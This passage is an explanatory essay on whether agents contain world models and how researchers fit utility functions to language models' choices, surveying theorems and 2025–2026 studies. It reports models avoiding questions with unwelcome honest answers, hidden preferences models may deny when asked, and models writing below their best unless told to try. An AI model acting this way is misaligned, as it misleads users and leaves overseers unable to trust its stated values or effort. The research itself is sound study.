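The proof derives its estimates from bets the agent makes. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with an unknown probability. We ask the robot to push it ten times, returning to the same spot after each attempt, and to achieve one of two goals, either that the door opens at most $r$ times or that it opens more than $r$ times. The robot must choose a goal with its first action, for instance by turning left for one and right for the other.

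If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of at most six openings in ten tries is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect robot therefore bets on "more than $r$" when $r is six or less, and on "at most $r$" when $r$ is seven or more. If we offer it the bet for each $r$ in turn, we can see that it switches at seven and estimate a probability of 0.7 without seeing the door.

A less reliable robot may switch bets at the wrong value of $r$, but only where the two bets have similar chances of winning. With $\delta=0.5$, it may choose either bet at $r=6$ or $r=7$, because the worse bet is still more than half as likely to win as the better one. At $r=5$ the chances are 15% and 85%, so it must choose the better bet. With more attempts, the range of $r$ where it may choose either bet shrinks as a share of the total.

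The argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. If a robot wants to get through either of two doors on its next move, and one opens 70% of the time and the other 40%, it needs to know only which is more likely to open. It would make the same choice if the figures were 7% and 4%. Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability.

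Another experiment tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound gave no guarantee of accuracy. The estimates were still accurate on average, and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Theorem 1 allowed the environment to be random, but it assumed that the agent sees everything and always acts the same way in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent with a higher failure rate could choose between the two options in every either-or goal by tossing a coin. Because the two options' chances of success add up to 1, the agent would succeed half the time. That is at least half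 as good as the best policy, but we learn nothing about the door from its choices.

Cifuentes also finds simpler bets that give faster estimates for agents that don't randomise. Suppose an agent would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on four failures in a row. If it always makes the better bet, the probability $p$ of success satisfies $(1-p)^4\le p\le(1-p)^3$, so $p$ is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

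When the agent sees only part of its surroundings, the extension requires goals to concern the real state of the world, so, oddly, an agent might achieve a goal without being able to tell. If goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could be perfect while knowing nothing about the world.

### What a utility description leaves out

These theorems expose a gap in the argument that, because agents can be described with utility functions, a machine could maximise any objective plugged into it. A thermostat has a utility function that matches its policy, even though it needs no information about how an open window or a broken heater would affect the room. To pursue other objectives in the same room, a maximiser built from that function would have to learn information that neither the thermostat nor the function contains.

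Richens and colleagues make a similar point about representation theorems. The beliefs that Savage's theorem derives from an agent's preferences need not reflect anything the agent has learned about the real world. One could even assign a utility function and a world model to a policy that chooses at random. An agent can be described this way whether it knows a great deal or nothing, so the description doesn't show that it has the knowledge a plug-in machine needs.

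The theorems show that the agent's policy contains the information, but they reveal less about how the machine works. Richens and colleagues avoid claiming that the agent uses this information to plan. An enormous table with a row for every history and every goal would also meet their definition.

### Searching now or having searched before

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes between direct and amortised optimisers. A direct optimiser searches for a good answer to the case in front of it, as the General Problem Solver did. An amortised optimiser has learned from many past cases a function that maps a situation directly to an answer. Training it takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, for example, used a trained network to suggest moves and a search to choose among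 them.

A direct optimiser that already has a world model is easy to redirect, as the chess program is. When an amortised optimiser is trained for one objective, that objective shapes its weights, and there may be no separate part for an engineer to edit. Zero-shot reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training on many objectives and making the objective an input. But Di Ventura and colleagues' definition excludes planning once the reward arrives, because planning could produce behaviour that the machine has not stored. Asadulaev and colleagues' method does search over $z$, but it only selects among stored policies.

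Researchers have also tried to redirect a network whose designers gave it no input for an objective. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often went to the top right anyway. Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze.

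The researchers could often draw the mouse towards a part of the maze by writing a large number into the matching place in such a grid, without retraining the network or moving the cheese. Their control was only partial. The mouse was harder to send to places far from its usual route to the top right, and the network seemed to hold several goals at once, which took effect in different situations. The network therefore contained something like a slot for an objective, although nobody had designed one. But the researchers could only put a maze location into it, and an objective such as "visit three squares in order" has no obvious place in a grid that marks where the cheese is.

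## Language models: fitted utilities and what drives behaviour

The maze network accepted only locations as goals, but people can give a language model almost any objective in ordinary words. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then, usually, to give useful answers. The same model will try to win at chess, shorten a contract or plan a holiday, depending on what the user asks for. This makes it look much like a plug-in machine, although it has no separate component in which a designer could write a utility function. The instruction is text in the prompt, and the same weights process the whole prompt.

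Three things can be mistaken for a language model's objective. The training reward is a number that a training program gives to the model's outputs and uses to adjust the model's weights. It normally has no effect once the model is in use. The instruction is what a user or designer writes in the prompt. The fitted utility is a set of numbers that an observer works out from the model's choices. For example, a company might reward a model for answers that people rate highly, a user might instruct it to alphabetise a list, and an observer might find that it picks the shorter list when it has a choice.

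A fitted utility describes a model's choices as if the model were maximising that utility, but researchers can test the description by checking whether the numbers that fit one set of choices also predict what the model does in other situations.

### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of statements such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". Some models favour the option in one position regardless of its content, so the researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

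They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies randomly around a mean from one choice to the next. Write $m_x$ and $v_x$ for the mean and variance of outcome $x$, and $m_y$ and $v_y$ for those of outcome $y$. The model picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below

$$z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}$$ A computer adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

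Suppose every variance is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. If a model picks lower poverty over the kayak 84% of the time, their means should differ by 1, because $\Phi(1)=0.84$. If it picks the kayak over a horse 69% of the time, their means should differ by 0.5. The three means could then be 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which predict that the model will pick lower poverty over the horse 93% of the time. If it mostly picked the horse over lower poverty instead, its choices would form a cycle, and no means could fit all three comparisons.

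Researchers therefore keep some comparisons out of the fitting and check how often the utilities predict the option the model preferred. These utilities depend only on outcomes, so unlike the policy-matching function, they can fail this test. Mazeika and colleagues found an accuracy of 92.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% when they fitted utilities to random answers.

The format does hide incomplete preferences. Omar, who couldn't rank his two treatments, would have to answer "A" or "B", and if his answers were mixed, the fit would assign the treatments about equal utility.

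### Coherence and capability

Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 23 models among 500 outcomes. If a model chose at random, a quarter of the triples of outcomes would form cycles, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In these models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

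They also found that a simple linear formula could predict an outcome's fitted utility from the internal activity of a large model, but did little better than chance with a small one. This shows that the large model's activity contains information about the utility, but not that the model uses it. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that a similar formula, worked out from a model's choices as a helpful assistant, could also be used to steer its choices. This worked even when the model was playing an evil character with roughly opposite preferences. So something inside these models seems to affect which option they pick.

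The fitted utilities were less good at predicting answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is far above chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities failed to predict almost 40% of the choices.

Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore tried to change the utilities of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it to match the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly with profiles drawn from US census data. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

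The network contained no utility function to replace, so Mazeika and colleagues had to retrain it on examples of the answers they wanted. The share of open questions on which the model named its highest-utility option then fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They consider this share mostly preserved, but both figures are low, so the new utilities describe the model's answers to forced choices much better than its answers to open questions.

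### Making one option better

If someone prefers a kayak to a mug, they should also prefer a better kayak to the same mug. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether language models' preferences follow this pattern. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, leaving out any that could vary only in quantity. A language model wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome by changing one property that made it desirable, and another model checked that the seven versions were in a sensible order.

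Ajayi and colleagues then had the models choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given outcome and statement if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. For example, it failed if it chose the fourth version over the statement ten times out of 20 but the better fifth version only nine times.

The average pass rate across 16 set-ups was 59.5%, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. They could evidently tell which version was better, but didn't apply that ordering consistently when comparing the versions with something else.

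The test is strict enough that a model can fail it by chance. If a model's true probabilities of choosing two neighbouring versions were 50% and 55%, it would choose the better one less often than the worse one in nearly a third of experiments with 20 independent trials. But chance probably explains only some of the failures, because Ajayi and colleagues used the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable, and most of the win rates were near 0 or 1.

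Their results also conflict with the idea that coherence simply increases with capability. The table shows pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The medium-sized model did best in both columns, and reasoning helped all three. But the pass rate of another model, GLM-4.5, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on.

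The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. A utility function can predict over 90% of choices and still miss many small reversals between similar options. Results also varied with the type of change. With reasoning on, the pass rate averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species but 39% for personal freedom. Changes in quantity seem to be easier still. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals saved. However, fitted utilities combine many comparisons, which smooths out the individual reversals that Ajayi and colleagues counted.

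### Choosing a task and having to do it

Models don't receive the things they say they would like, such as a kayak, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to start on the one they chose. In one experiment the tasks were questions, mostly from Quora. In another they came from GDPval, a set of realistic work assignments from 44 occupations. In a third, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures.

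More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever task was in a certain position, which can itself cause cycles. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for work assignments. The correlation for work assignments is too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

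The models shared many preferences. They chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers the asker would not want to hear. The fitted scores imply that a model would pick such a question over one with no unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time, other things being equal.

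Wang and colleagues let the models write about any topic, then constructed questions that would produce similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all nine categories of questions that people had actually asked.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain these preferences. Developers reward models for doing tedious work and have no obvious reason to reward abstract reflection. The fitted utility is therefore not just a copy of the training reward. But training can have effects that nobody rewarded, and the models learned from a great deal of human writing before they were trained with rewards. Wang and colleagues couldn't test the models at that earlier stage, so they can't say where the preferences came from.

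Because the model has to do the task it picks, its choice is more than a survey answer. But the experiment measures only which task the model picks, not whether it works harder on tasks or for outcomes that it prefers.

### Offering a preferred outcome for good work

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for what they preferred. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and enacting political policies. Fitting each model separately in each area produced 28 sets of utilities, which predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. Every set had an accuracy of at least 0.889.

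The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry was the best. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

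The judges called more than half of these 8,400 comparisons a tie. Among the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. It had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

This result would mean little if the models couldn't vary the quality of their writing or the judges couldn't notice the difference, so Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt.

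| Entry written with | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A high-utility outcome | A low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An instruction to try hard | The same prompt without it | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause to be funded | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| A high-utility outcome | The prompt without the instruction to try hard | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

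The instruction to try hard improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also made failure reports about 66 words longer, a difference that doesn't depend on a judge's taste. But failure reports for high-utility outcomes were less than two words longer than those for low-utility outcomes.

Larger differences in utility didn't reliably help either, and a promise to save 1,000 people produced no better writing than no promise. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. The interval still allows for a small effect, with a win rate of up to 53.6%. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models because of the cost.

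### Why the offer might not have worked

A maximiser might also have written equally well for high and low outcomes. If writing well has no downside for it, it should do its best for any outcome that is better than nothing. Saving one person is better than nothing, even if saving 1,000 is better still. The fitted utilities have no natural zero, so we can't use them to identify which outcomes are better than nothing.

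A maximiser that cared about saving people, and believed the promise that good writing would save them, should already have been writing as well as it could. Telling the models to try hard improved their writing a lot, so they had not been doing their best. They also wrote no better to save 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake.

The models may not have believed the promise. A sponsor who saves 1,000 people because of an essay is not very plausible, and these models have probably read many invented scenarios. The results for harmful causes show that the promised outcome can affect the writing. But training may have taught the models to hold back whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, even if they don't expect it to happen, so disbelief remains a serious possibility.

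The wording of the prompt may also have mattered. Its instruction to focus solely on the topic may have led the models to ignore the sponsor. The instruction to try hard came at the end, where it may have had more influence. But position can't be the whole explanation, because the harmful causes were in the same place as the preferred outcomes and did have an effect.

Another possibility is that the utilities describe how models compare options and have little to do with how much effort they make. Other results fit this reading. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Recommending a charity, like picking a question to answer, is a choice between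 options.

Even utilities fitted only to choices depend on the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers in standard one-off tests and to their moves in strategic games. The preferences fitted to the tests put more weight on the partner's payoff and on the environment than those fitted to the games.

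In these studies, many models choose consistently enough for a utility function to predict further choices of the same kind, but the predictions become less reliable when the options or the setting change. So far, the fitted utilities have not predicted how hard a model will work. These results count against treating a high fitted utility as proof of a goal that the model will pursue by any means it has, but they don't show that language models have no such goals.

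### Written instructions as objectives

Because an instruction affected effort so strongly, a designer might hope to write a utility function in the prompt and have the model maximise it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with medical decisions. Four model set-ups, two of them versions of GPT-5, had to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

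Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring, and the model assigns a 30% probability to disease. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing the disease, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the designer raises the penalty for deferring to 0.8, the model should diagnose the disease.

Yamin and colleagues asked the models for their probabilities and, separately, for their decisions, then found the costs that best explained the decisions. With an ordinary prompt, these fitted costs accounted for 61% to 82% of a model's decisions. The costs the models reported when asked accounted for only 24% to 60%, so asking a model for its objective is less reliable than inferring it from the model's decisions.

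When the prompt specified the costs, the fitted costs usually moved towards the specified values, but often stopped short or went too far. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning and in 25% with very little. The instruction could therefore change the objective, but only imprecisely.

Yamin and colleagues also gave the models the correct probability of disease. In a plug-in machine, this would leave the utility function unchanged, but in these models it changed the fitted costs too, and the models became less willing to defer. Predictions that held the costs fixed failed to identify where the extra information would help most, while predictions that used the new costs did much better. A designer who had adjusted the costs in a prompt might therefore have to adjust them again after adding a better forecast.
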